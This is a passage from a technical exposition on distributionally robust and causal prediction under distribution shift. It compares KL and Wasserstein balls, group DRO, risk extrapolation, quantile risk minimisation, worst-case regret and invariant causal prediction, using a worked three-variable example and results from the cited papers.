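One common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from the training distribution P, which is the average of ln(q/p) under Q. It is 0 if Q equals P and infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event with probability 0 under P. A KL ball of radius ρ contains every Q with a divergence of at most ρ.

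Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe distributionally robust supervised learning as a game in which an opponent reweights the training cases. The opponent cannot add new cases, so no KL ball contains the distribution produced by an intervention that sets X2 to exactly 10.

With Gaussian noise, one can calculate the worst case exactly. The error of a linear predictor is Gaussian with some variance s². To raise its mean square to k·s², the opponent does best to make the error Gaussian with variance k·s² and leave the distribution of everything else, given the error, as it was. This costs a divergence of (k − 1 − ln k)/2. The worst-case risk is therefore k·s², where k > 1 solves

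$$\tfrac12\,(k-1-\ln k)=\rho$$

The factor k depends on the radius but not on the predictor, so the ball multiplies every linear predictor's risk by the same number.

| Radius ρ | Factor k | X1/2 + X2/2 | (2/3)X2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.81 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 3.35 | 10 | 5 | 6.67 | 10 |

At every radius, the least-squares predictor has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor, linear or nonlinear, and the causal predictor has twice that risk. The least-squares error is independent of the covariates, and the worst-case distribution for the least-squares predictor changes only the error's variance, so X1/2 + X2/2 is still the conditional mean of Y under that distribution.

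The earlier result, that one decoupling intervention is enough to make the causal predictor minimax, requires that Y's equation and its noise stay the same. The ball also contains distributions that break this requirement. The environment in which the X2 column is shuffled has a divergence of 1.45, so any ball of at least that radius contains it. At that radius k is 5.6, and the worst-case risks are 2.8 for least squares and 5.6 for X1. X1's worst-case risk is this high because the ball includes distributions in which e has 5.6 times its usual variance.

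Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. If the loss only counts mistakes, the opponent can only shift weight from correctly classified cases to misclassified ones. The worst-case error rate therefore increases with the training error rate until it reaches 100%. With ρ = 0.1, for example, a 10% error rate can rise to 26%, and a 20% error rate to 40%. Minimising the worst-case error rate thus gives the classifier that fits the training distribution best. For regression, they show that the method is equivalent to ordinary fitting with a loss that penalises large errors more steeply. This can change the solution when the noise isn't Gaussian, and it makes the fit sensitive to outliers.

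They attribute the problem partly to the set being too flexible, and propose restricting it with assumptions about the structure of the shift. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) similarly proposes keeping only the distributions in the ball that interventions on chosen variables can produce. Its set allows the distribution of some features, such as age, to shift by a bounded amount.

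The answer in the example changes if we apply the same idea to the equation for X2, so that only this equation can change and the divergence is at most ρ. The causal predictor is then minimax once ρ reaches 1/2, the divergence of the decoupling shift v = −e. For smaller ρ, a predictor with a small positive weight on X2 does better in the worst case. The KL ball therefore gives least squares because it allows Y's equation to change as easily as any other, not because its radius is too small.

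### Moving the training cases

A Wasserstein ball lets the opponent change the values of the cases instead of their weights. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is the smallest root mean square distance that the cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. Setting X2 to exactly 10 gives a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of about 10.1 from the original, whereas the KL divergence is infinite.

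Stefansson and colleagues let the covariates move but not Y. For an order-2 ball of radius r, the worst-case risk of a linear predictor is then

$$\big(s+r\,\lVert b\rVert_*\big)^2$$

where s is the root-mean-square error on the training data and the starred norm measures the size of the weights. Which norm it is depends on how one measures distance between cases. For ordinary (Euclidean) distance, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

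The formula is easiest to derive when only X2 can move. If X2 moves by v, the error changes from R to R − bv. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so the root mean square of the new error is at most s + r|b|. The opponent reaches this limit by moving X2 in proportion to the error, in the direction that increases the error's magnitude. The worst-case risk is therefore (s + r|b|)².

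The order of the ball matters because the loss is squared. A ball of order 1 limits the average distance moved to r, so the opponent can move a fraction r/M of the cases by a distance M. This adds about b²rM to the risk, which grows without limit as M does. In a ball of infinite order, no case may move by more than r. Stefansson and colleagues note that this is the same as adversarial training, in which each training input is perturbed as harmfully as possible within a fixed limit.

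The table shows the minimax weights on X1 and X2 in the three-variable example, for Euclidean distance and order 2.

| Radius r | Both covariates can move | Only X2 can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.46 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.21 and 0.35 | 1 and 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

If both covariates can move at equal cost, the weight on the cause also shrinks, and it shrinks faster than the weight on the effect. For r ≥ 1.58, the best linear predictor always predicts 0. At r = 1, the causal predictor has a worst-case risk of 4, twice that of always predicting 0.

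The contrast is sharper if the distance between two cases is the largest change in any one covariate. The penalty is then the sum of the absolute weights, and the method is the square-root lasso, a well-known procedure for selecting variables. In the example, as r rises to 0.58, the weight on X1, the cause, falls to 0, while the weight on X2, the effect, stays at 1/2. For r between 0.58 and 1.41, the method selects only the effect.

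These balls allow X1 to change while Y stays the same. This happens when a customer declares a safety feature that the car doesn't have, but a customer who actually fits the feature also lowers the probability of a claim. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) makes the same objection to many popular measures of robustness, which are based on how far an input must move before its classification changes and don't account for how the move may also change the value to be predicted.

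If only X2 can move, the best weight on it is

$$b=\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{r}{\sqrt{2-r^2}}\Big)\quad\text{for } r\le 1$$

and 0 for larger r. The causal predictor is therefore exactly optimal from r = 1, although the set is bounded. With shifts that were independent of the noise, this happened only in the limit of unlimited shifts, and the best weight at the same size was still 1/3. The difference comes from the opponent's freedom to look at the noise. A ball of radius 1 is just large enough to contain the shift v = −e, after which X2 carries no information about e, so no rule of any kind has a worst-case risk below 1.

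Under the infinite-order version, the causal predictor is the best linear predictor when r is at least 1.25. The opponent needs a larger radius there because it cannot concentrate its budget on the cases with large errors.

### Several training environments

A ball-shaped uncertainty set can be defined around a single training distribution. With several training distributions, one can build the set from the differences between them. Group DRO minimises the largest risk over the training environments, which also minimises the largest risk over all mixtures of them.

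Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, go beyond the mixtures by allowing negative weights. With two environments, their criterion is

(1 + λ) × (larger risk) − λ × (smaller risk),

where λ ≥ 0 sets how far to extrapolate. At λ = 0 this is group DRO, and a very large λ forces the two risks to be equal.

Suppose that one training environment is undisturbed and the other adds an independent shift with second moment 1 to X2. Group DRO then gives X2 the weight 1/3. Risk extrapolation gives it 1/(3 + λ), which is the minimax weight for shifts with second moment 1 + λ. At λ = 9, training on two environments that differ by a shift of size 1 therefore yields the minimax predictor for shifts of size about 3.2. As λ grows, the predictor approaches X1.

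A second version, V-REx, adds β times the variance of the risks to their sum. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable in practice. In this example the variance is b⁴/4, which is tiny when b is small, so β has to grow about a thousandfold for each tenfold reduction in the weight on X2. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx lacks theoretical support, and they propose a slightly different penalty.

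Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks identify the causal weights in a linear model if all causes of Y are observed and the training environments include interventions that set each covariate to three distinct values. The example shows why three values are needed. If an intervention sets X2 to x, the risk is (1 − a)² + 1 + b²x². The values 10 and −10 give equal risks for every b, but adding the value 0 forces b to be 0. Setting X1 to three different values forces a + b = 1, so with b = 0 only the predictor X1 remains.

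If the environments differ in other ways, requiring equal risk in both leads to other predictors. For each kind of difference, the table gives the linear predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risk in both environments.

| What differs between the environments | Best predictor with equal risks |
|---|---|
| X2 has an independent shift | X1 |
| Y has an independent shift | X2 |
| X1 has a different variance | X1/2 + X2/2 |

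In each row, this predictor is minimax among linear predictors if later changes of the same kind can be arbitrarily large. Equal risks across environments therefore give the causal predictor only if the environments differ by interventions that disturb the effects of Y but not Y's own equation. Krueger and colleagues accordingly describe the aim as robustness to whichever shifts are present in training.

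Risk extrapolation can also perform badly when the outcome is noisier in one environment than in another. Let X1 be the only covariate and Y = X1 + e in both environments. In the first, X1 has variance 4 and e has variance 1, and in the second these variances are swapped. The causal predictor has risks of 1 and 4. Always predicting 0 has a risk of 5 in both environments, but risk extrapolation ranks it above the causal predictor when λ exceeds 1/3, because its risks are equal. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish noise from a poor fit, and it did poorly in their simulations when the noise in Y varied between environments. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation of the data with the same best predictor in every environment, did well in those simulations.

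The main test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" used images of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the class. Green digits belonged to one class 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. A rule that relies on shape alone can get at most 75% right.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
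| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |

Group DRO fails because colour is a good predictor in both training environments and in every mixture of them. The accuracies of the successful methods probably overestimate how well they work, because some results in this comparison come from settings tuned on the test data. In DomainBed, a standard suite of tests, V-REx scored 52.1% on a version of the same task and ordinary training scored 52.0% when the settings were chosen using only the training environments. The two were also within one percentage point of each other on three other image datasets.

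### Distances or interventions

Bühlmann places causal prediction within distributionally robust optimisation, citing Meinshausen's *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (2018). He contrasts sets of distributions fixed in advance by a metric and a radius with sets determined by a causal model and the observed differences between environments. Christiansen and colleagues believe that, in many problems, interventions usefully describe how test data differ from training data. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) add in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* that Wasserstein sets make predictions overly conservative, because the worst distribution can lie anywhere within the radius.

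The example supports causal predictors when a change is large but confined to one variable. Shifting X2 by 10 gives a KL divergence of 50 and a Wasserstein distance of 10. Minimising worst-case risk over a KL ball of radius 50 gives least squares, which has risk 25.5 after the shift. Doing the same over a Wasserstein ball of radius 10 in which both covariates can move gives "always 0", which has risk 2. The predictor X1 has risk 1, but neither method gives it, because both balls also allow many changes other than a shift in X2.

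The objection is that the causal model is itself an unverified assumption. With Gaussian noise, a model in which X2 causes Y and Y causes X1 fits the undisturbed data exactly as well as the true one. Someone who believed it would predict (2/3)X2 and have risk 45 after a shift of 10, compared with 25.5 for least squares, which requires no causal assumption.

Christiansen and colleagues partly answer this by using the causal model only as a "technical device" for generating distributions, much as others use a ball of distributions. The model has to reproduce the training distribution and, through its interventions, the test distributions, but it may be wrong about other causal relationships. Data can test the first requirement but not the second, which concerns distributions that nobody has observed. The reversed model above, for example, reproduces the training distribution but not the test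 distributions.

A distance has the same weakness. Its user has to choose a radius and the cost of moving each covariate, and in the Wasserstein calculation the costs determined whether the result was the causal predictor or "always 0". Letting only X2 move, with X1 and Y fixed, amounts to assuming that a disturbance of X2 affects neither of them. Someone who knows enough to set the costs this way already knows the relevant part of the causal graph.

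Using a distance to define the set of distributions is better justified for sampling error, which can distort a finite dataset in any direction and shrinks as the dataset grows. Stefansson and colleagues show that with a Wasserstein radius proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, the prediction error on the training inputs can fall at the same rate. They also show that the radius can be chosen without knowing how noisy Y is. Hu and colleagues distinguish this use from their own, in which the radius stays fixed as n grows because the population itself may change.

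Learning the set of future distributions from several environments, as anchor regression does, reduces the reliance on a known graph but still requires a model of how disturbances spread. Sola and colleagues extend this approach to nonlinear problems by assuming that some transformation of the covariates, which a neural network can learn, makes the causal relations linear. The environments must also be varied enough. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) classifies earlier methods by what they allow the training data to leave undetermined. Those for bounded shifts allow this for the causal weights, but none of them allows it for the set of future distributions.

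## Worst case, average and quantile

A minimax predictor depends only on the environments where prediction is hardest, however rare they are. This makes sense when the environments' probabilities are unknown, someone hostile chooses the environments, or one very large error would be ruinous. But an insurer that deals with a thousand garages can often offset large errors at one garage with small errors at the others, or it may only need its error to stay below some level at 95% of them.

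Three other criteria are in common use:

- **Average risk** is the expected risk when the environment is a random draw from some distribution over environments.
- **Quantile risk** at level α, such as 95%, is the smallest number t for which a randomly drawn environment has risk at most t with probability at least α.
- **Worst-case regret** is the largest gap, over a set of environments, between the predictor's risk and the lowest risk that any predictor could have had in the same environment.

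The average and the quantile require probabilities for the environments. Regret, like the worst case, requires only a set.

### Average and quantile in the three-variable example

Suppose X2 is shifted by the same amount v for every case in an environment, and v follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 across environments. With weight 1 − b on X1 and b on X2, the risk in an environment is (1 − b)² + b²(1 + v²), as before. Since v² is 1 on average, the average risk is (1 − b)² + 2b², which is smallest at b = 1/3. This is also the minimax weight for shifts with second moment at most 1, and the weight that least squares gives on pooled data from very many such environments.

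The risk rises with v², so its α-quantile is the risk at v² = q, where q is the α-quantile of v². The weight that minimizes this quantile of the risk is 1/(2 + q), which is 0.41 for the median (q = 0.455) and 0.17 for the 95% quantile (q = 3.84).

| Predictor | Weight on X2 | Average risk | Median risk | 95% quantile of risk | Environments where X1 alone does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| least squares, undisturbed data | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.46 | 16% |
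| best for the median | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.15 | 9% |
| best for the average | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 5% |
| best for the 95% quantile | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.2% |
| X1 alone (causal) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

The causal predictor has the highest average and median risk in the table, but it is the only one with a finite worst-case risk. The best weight approaches 0 slowly, and only as α tends to 1. A weight of 0.05 is best at α = 0.99998, which leaves out about one environment in 45,000.

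If the shifts are bounded, the best predictor is not causal even in the limit α → 1. Suppose v is uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, which also gives it variance 1. Then q never exceeds 3, and the best weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as α goes from 0 to 1.

### Worst-case regret

Some environments are hard for every predictor, and they can dominate the worst-case risk. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. In one environment the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only permitted predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

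| Prediction | Risk, outcome always 0.1 | Risk, outcome 0 or 1 | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Choosing by worst-case risk gives 0.6, because it is slightly better in the environment where nobody can predict well, even though it is far off in the environment where prediction is easy. Choosing by regret gives 0.3. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) makes the same point about classifiers: if the best possible error in one environment is 1/2, a classifier with error 1/2 in every environment can be minimax.

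Minimizing worst-case regret can also select a poor predictor. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two environments and three predictors. The first predictor has a risk of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. The second predictor has a risk slightly above 0.5 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second. The third has risks of 0 and 1, so the lowest possible risks in the two environments are 0 and 0.4. The worst-case regret is 0.5 for the first predictor, slightly more for the second and 0.6 for the third. Minimizing it therefore selects the first predictor, although the second is much better in one environment and almost as good in the other.

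In the three-variable example the answer depends on what the benchmark predictor may do. If v is constant within an environment and the benchmark may subtract it, the benchmark's risk is always 0.5. The regret is then the risk minus 0.5, and both criteria select the same predictor. Suppose instead that v varies from case to case with mean 0 and second moment s², and that all the noise is Gaussian. The lowest possible risk is now 1 − 1/(2 + s²), and the regret of weight b is

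$$\frac{\big(1-b\,(2+s^2)\big)^2}{2+s^2}$$

If s can be anything up to t, the largest regret occurs at s = 0 or at s = t. The best b makes the regret equal at both ends, which gives

$$b=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(2+t^2)}}$$

The weight that minimizes the maximum regret is the geometric mean of 1/2 and 1/(2 + t²), the best weights for the two extremes. At t = 3 it is 0.21, more than twice the minimax weight of 0.09. Its maximum regret is 0.16, compared with 0.33 for the minimax weight and 0.5 for the causal predictor. If t is unlimited, only b = 0 has bounded regret, so the causal predictor is optimal among linear predictors under this criterion too.

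Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) explain in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that if the permitted predictors include the conditional mean of Y for every environment, the regret in an environment is the mean squared distance between the predictor and that conditional mean. Changing the variance of the noise does not change this distance.

### When the causal predictor also wins on average

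In the example above, X1 has a higher average risk than pooled least squares. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 2, that the order can reverse. Their model has an invariant set of covariates that determines Y up to noise, and one further covariate that is an effect of Y. The strength γ of this effect differs between environments. In the notation of the three-variable example,

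- Y = X1 + e
- X2 = γY + n

and γ is an independent draw for each environment, with mean μ and variance Σ². Pooled least squares gives X2 some weight b, and X1 the weight 1 − gb, where g is the average of γ over the training environments. In a new environment the error is

b(g − γ)X1 + (1 − bγ)e − bn.

Squaring this and averaging over the new γ gives the average risk

$$1-2b\mu+b^2\big[(g-\mu)^2+\mu^2+2\Sigma^2+1\big]$$

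The invariant predictor X1 has risk 1. Only the term −2bμ can bring the risk of pooled least squares below 1, and this term vanishes if μ = 0. Any nonzero weight on X2 then raises the risk above 1. Pooled least squares still gives X2 some weight, because the average of γ over a few training environments is almost never exactly 0.

If μ is not 0, the invariant predictor wins only when the environments vary enough. Suppose that μ = 1 and there are two training environments, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5. Pooled least squares then puts weight 0.4 on X2, and its average risk over new environments is 0.52 + 0.32Σ². This exceeds 1 once Σ² exceeds 1.5. (The paper's formula for this threshold has a wrong sign in its last term, but the conclusion that enough variation reverses the order is correct.)

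The advantage comes from the small number of training environments. With very many of them, pooled least squares minimises the average risk over new environments among all linear predictors, so predicting from X1 alone cannot do better. If μ = 0, the two predictors coincide in the limit, and if μ = 1, the average risk of pooled least squares is 1 − 1/(2 + 2Σ²), which is always below 1. An average effect of exactly 0 is also a special case. X2 must then rise with Y in some environments and fall with it in others, with the effects balancing out, and it would be unusual for invoices to fall as repair costs rise.

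Rojas-Carulla and colleagues illustrate the case μ = 0 with 10,000 simulations of two training environments, drawing the variances of the covariates and the values of γ at random. Pooled least squares always had the higher expected error, and the gap grew with Σ². They calculated the errors from the formula in their proof, so the simulation shows the size of the effect but does not test the model. On real school data, their method did no better or worse than pooling, which they attribute to the schools being too similar.

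### The quantile reading of anchor regression

The weights 1/(2 + q) have the same form as the anchor regression weights 1/(2 + γ), where γ is now the penalty. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence. If X, Y and the anchors A are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, then for every b the α-quantile of E[(Y − Xᵀb)² | A], the risk given the anchors, equals the anchor regression objective with

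γ = the α-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

That distribution is the distribution of the square of a standard Gaussian variable. The argument has three steps:

1. Given A, the error of a linear predictor is Gaussian. Its mean depends linearly on A, and its variance is the same for every A.
2. The risk given A is therefore that variance plus the square of the mean. The variance is the left term of the anchor objective.
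3. Across environments, the mean is Gaussian with expectation 0, so its square is its own variance times a chi-squared variable. Replacing that variable by its α-quantile gives the penalty term.

The anchors affect the risk only through the mean error, which is a single number, so there is one degree of freedom regardless of the number of anchors.

| Quantile α | Penalty γ | Weight on X2 in the example |
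|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 1 (least squares) | 0.33 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 3.84 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 0.12 |

Someone who wants a guarantee for 95% of environments can therefore set γ = 3.84 without deciding how large a shift to allow. The result requires that future anchors follow the same distribution as those in training and that everything is Gaussian, but it doesn't require a structural causal model. For the bicycle rentals described earlier, the formula would give γ = 2.7 for the 90% quantile and 0.004 for the 5% quantile. The values that worked best on held-out days were about 2 and 0.35, respectively.

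### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, drop the Gaussian assumption and allow any kind of predictor. They assume that training and future environments are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Each predictor f then has a distribution of risks across environments, and the method minimises its α-quantile:

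$$\min_f\ \inf\big\{t:\ \Pr_{e}\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}$$

At α = 1, the α-quantile of the risk is the worst case, except that it ignores environments with probability zero. At α = 0.5 it is the median, so it matches the average if every predictor's median risk equals its mean risk. This condition fails in the three-variable example, where a few large shifts pull the mean above the median.

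The practical algorithm, EQRM, works as follows:

1. Compute the predictor's risk in each training environment.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these risks, either a single Gaussian curve or a sum of small Gaussian curves, one centred on each risk.
3. Change the predictor so as to lower the α-quantile of the fitted distribution, and repeat.

The smoothing matters because the fitted curve extends beyond the largest risk seen in training. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of cases per environment increase. They say that with few environments, α still controls how cautious the predictor is but no longer has a precise meaning as a probability.

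**The causal limit.** With a single Gaussian curve, the objective is the mean of the training risks plus z times their standard deviation, where z is the α-quantile of a standard Gaussian variable. As α tends to 1, z grows without limit and forces the standard deviation to zero. The result is the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risks in all training environments. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this is the causal predictor under these conditions:

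- Y is a linear function of observed covariates plus noise, the predictors are linear and the loss is squared error.
- The causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, which rules out changes in the variance of Y's noise.
- No other linear predictor has equal risks in all the training environments that are as low as the causal predictor's.

The last condition is more general than in comparable earlier theorems because it does not require particular interventions. Shifting each covariate in a separate environment is enough.

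EQRM tends to the causal predictor as α tends to 1 because of the curve fitted to the risks, not because of the quantile itself. When v lies between −√3 and √3, the true quantile criterion never takes the weight on X2 below 0.2. EQRM with a Gaussian curve and very many environments gives a lower weight once α exceeds about 0.987, and the weight goes to 0 in the limit, so the predictor protects against shifts that cannot occur. With Gaussian shifts, EQRM instead gives too high a weight for realistic values of α. At α = 0.99 the weight is 0.16 instead of 0.12, because the true distribution of risks has a longer tail than the fitted curve. The resulting predictor is the best one for the 96% quantile, not the 99% quantile.

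**Experiments.** Eastwood and colleagues simulated the same causal graph, X1 → Y → X2, in 1,000 environments that differed in how noisy X2 was. For each quantile, the predictor trained for that quantile had the lowest risk, and its weights on X1 and X2 approached 1 and 0 as α tended to 1. On the coloured digits described earlier, EQRM reached 71.4% test accuracy when training started from an ordinary fit, about the same as V-REx (71.6%), but only 53.4% from a random start.

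The most informative test used animal photographs from 243 camera traps for training and 48 others for testing. Each trap is an environment.

| Method | Average risk | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
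| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ordinary training even on the worst new trap. With α = 0.9 and α = 0.99, EQRM did best at the matching quantile, but with α = 0.5 it did not have the lowest median. EQRM also beat ordinary training on average, which the theory does not predict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 traps may be too few, or that the test traps are harder than a random draw.

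On a second dataset, with about 44,000 groups of molecules in each of training and testing, ordinary training had the lowest average risk (0.051, against 0.053 for EQRM with α = 0.99), while EQRM reduced the worst risk from 16.0 to 7.2. The groups contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst group may reflect one or two unusual molecules. The printed quantiles for invariant risk minimisation and group DRO on this dataset are identical to the camera-trap figures, so they can't be used for comparison. On five image datasets with four or six environments each, too few for quantiles to mean much, EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy and ordinary training 63.3%.

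Later work has mostly adopted parts of the idea. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the method and its argument that protection against arbitrary environments is impossible. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) uses quantiles differently, predicting a quantile of Y instead of its mean while keeping the worst case over environments. Its invariant predictor is optimal over all changes that preserve that quantile of Y given the invariant covariates, so the rest of Y's distribution may change.

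### How much caution

Optimizing for the worst case can increase both the average risk and the risk in most environments. In the three-variable example, the causal predictor's average risk is 50% higher than it needs to be, and the predictor with weight 1/3 on X2 beats it in 95% of environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the causal parameter unnecessarily conservative because real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large.

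A 95% quantile ignores the other 5% of environments, however bad they are. Suppose that one environment in a hundred has a shift of 100 and the others are as before. The best weight for the 95% quantile falls only from 0.17 to 0.16, and the risk in the rare environment is then about 261. The average leads to a much more cautious choice here. Its best weight falls from 0.33 to 0.01, because the average depends on the size of the rare loss as well as its frequency. Another option is the superquantile, which in this case is the average risk over the worst 5% of environments. Its best weight falls from 0.13 to 0.0005 when the rare environment is included. All these figures assume that the rare environment is known. If no such environment appears in training, no criterion based on estimated probabilities can allow for it.

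The number of training environments limits every estimate of this kind. With ten environments, the probability that at least one lies above the 95% quantile is only 40%, and raising that probability to 95% takes 59 environments. With fewer than 59, a "95%" predictor depends mainly on the assumed shape of the tail. Group DRO does not solve this, because its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments. Freni and colleagues prove the same guarantee for the largest training regret, so switching to regret does not help either.

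Eastwood and colleagues answer that worst-case methods make an assumption too, that only certain kinds of shift can occur, and that this one is "difficult to justify and impossible to test". One can at least arrange for their own assumption to hold, for example by drawing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying the predictor in all the others. They concede that environments are rarely independent draws in practice, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals may differ from the old ones.

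Random sampling does not help when people change the data in response to the predictor, as the customers and garages do in the prediction games. The distribution of environments then depends on the predictor, so probabilities estimated before its release no longer apply. An average or a quantile also does not show who bears the errors. An insurer can offset a bad garage against good ones, but a patient at the one hospital where the predictor fails does not benefit from its accuracy elsewhere.

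## Whether training data reveal the worst-case optimal predictor

If the causal model and the set of interventions are known, the theorems determine which predictor is minimax. But many causal models can fit the same training data, and their minimax predictors may differ, so the data may not determine which predictor to use.

### Distribution generalisation

Christiansen and colleagues make this question precise. Take a class of models, and consider all the models in it that produce exactly the training distribution. The training distribution admits *distribution generalisation* to a set of interventions if, for every ε > 0, some single predictor f satisfies

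$$\sup_{i}\ \mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]\;-\;\inf_{g}\ \sup_{i}\ \mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

in every one of these models M, where M(i) is the model after intervention i. The same f has to work in all of them because nobody can tell which is true. The definition assumes that the training distribution is known exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot help where it fails.

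The training data do not determine the worst-case optimal predictor in the mileage example without fuel vouchers. A model with any causal slope β, such as 1, 1.5 or 2, can fit the same Gaussian data with a suitable choice of the hidden part of Y. If a lottery then assigns mileage with its usual variance, a predictor with slope b has a risk 2(b − β)² above the lowest possible. No b keeps this difference small for every β.

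The vouchers identify β and so remove the problem for lotteries. More generally, Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalisation is possible if all models that fit the training data agree on the distribution of X and Y after every intervention in the set.

### Knowing the causal function may not be enough

Their Proposition 4.2 describes a case where the data identify the causal function but not the minimax predictor. In terms of the mileage example, suppose that a delivery firm keeps a private stress score H on its drivers. Let H = σh, where h has variance 1 and σ is the scale of the score, and let

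- X = Z + e1 + H/σ
- Y = X + e2 + H/σ

where Z is the voucher. Because H/σ is just h, the scale cancels, and nothing that the insurer observes depends on it. The vouchers still identify the causal slope, 1.

The firm now sets each driver's mileage equal to the stress score, so X = H. Mileage is then σh and cost is σh + h + e2. The best slope is therefore 1 + 1/σ, and σ is the only number we cannot learn from the training data.

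| Scale σ | Best slope | Its risk | Risk of the causal slope, 1 | Risk of the least-squares slope, 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 6.44 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 2 | 1,046 |

All four rows fit the same training data, and no single slope is close to optimal in all of them. Christiansen and colleagues prove that every slope other than the causal one can do arbitrarily badly. The causal slope is not optimal in any row, but its risk never exceeds the lowest possible risk by more than 1, the variance of h. One cannot improve on it without knowing the score's scale.

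The difficulty comes from letting the hidden variable affect X in a new way, so Christiansen and colleagues restrict the interventions. In a confounding-preserving intervention, as they call it, the hidden variables may enter the new equation for X only through the same term as in the old one. All shifts that are independent of the noise qualify. If the data identify the causal function, they also determine the minimax predictor, provided that every intervention in the set is confounding-preserving or at least one is a decoupling intervention. In the mileage example with v² = 9, knowing the slope of 1 is enough to calculate the best slope, 1.09. This result requires that the interventions keep X within the range seen in training, a condition discussed in the next section.

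### Searching for the parents

Without hidden common causes, finding the causal function amounts to finding the parents of Y. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, uses the fact that the parents form an invariant set. It tests, for every set of covariates, whether the distribution of Y given that set is the same in all training environments. It outputs the covariates common to all the sets that pass.

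If each test has a 5% error rate, the true set of parents passes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it passes, every covariate common to all the passing sets must be a parent. So with a probability of at least 95%, the output contains only parents, although it may omit some or all of them.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run the same kind of test for a different purpose. Their subset search works as follows:

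1. For each set of covariates, regress Y on that set using the pooled training data.
2. Test whether the regression errors have the same distribution in all training environments. For Gaussian data this can be a test for equal variances.
3. Among the sets that pass, choose the one with the smallest error on held-out training data.

With unlimited data, the two methods give these results in the three-variable example:

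| What differs between training environments | Sets that pass | Invariant causal prediction | Subset search |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four | no covariates | X1 and X2 |
| X2 is shifted | none of the covariates; X1 | no covariates | X1 |
| X1 is shifted | X1; X1 and X2 | X1 | X1 and X2 |
| both are shifted | X1 | X1 | X1 |

Invariant causal prediction finds the parent only if the training data include disturbances of the parent, and the subset search excludes the child only if they include disturbances of the child. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out the extreme case in the top row, where invariant causal prediction uses no covariates. They consider the method unsuitable for prediction, though it was not designed for that.

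The third row shows that a set can be invariant in training but not later. The set {X1, X2} passes every test because the equation for X2 has not changed so far. If X2 later shifts by 10, the predictor X1/2 + X2/2 has risk 25.5, while the output of invariant causal prediction has risk 1. More data from the same environments would not help, because the set is invariant in them.

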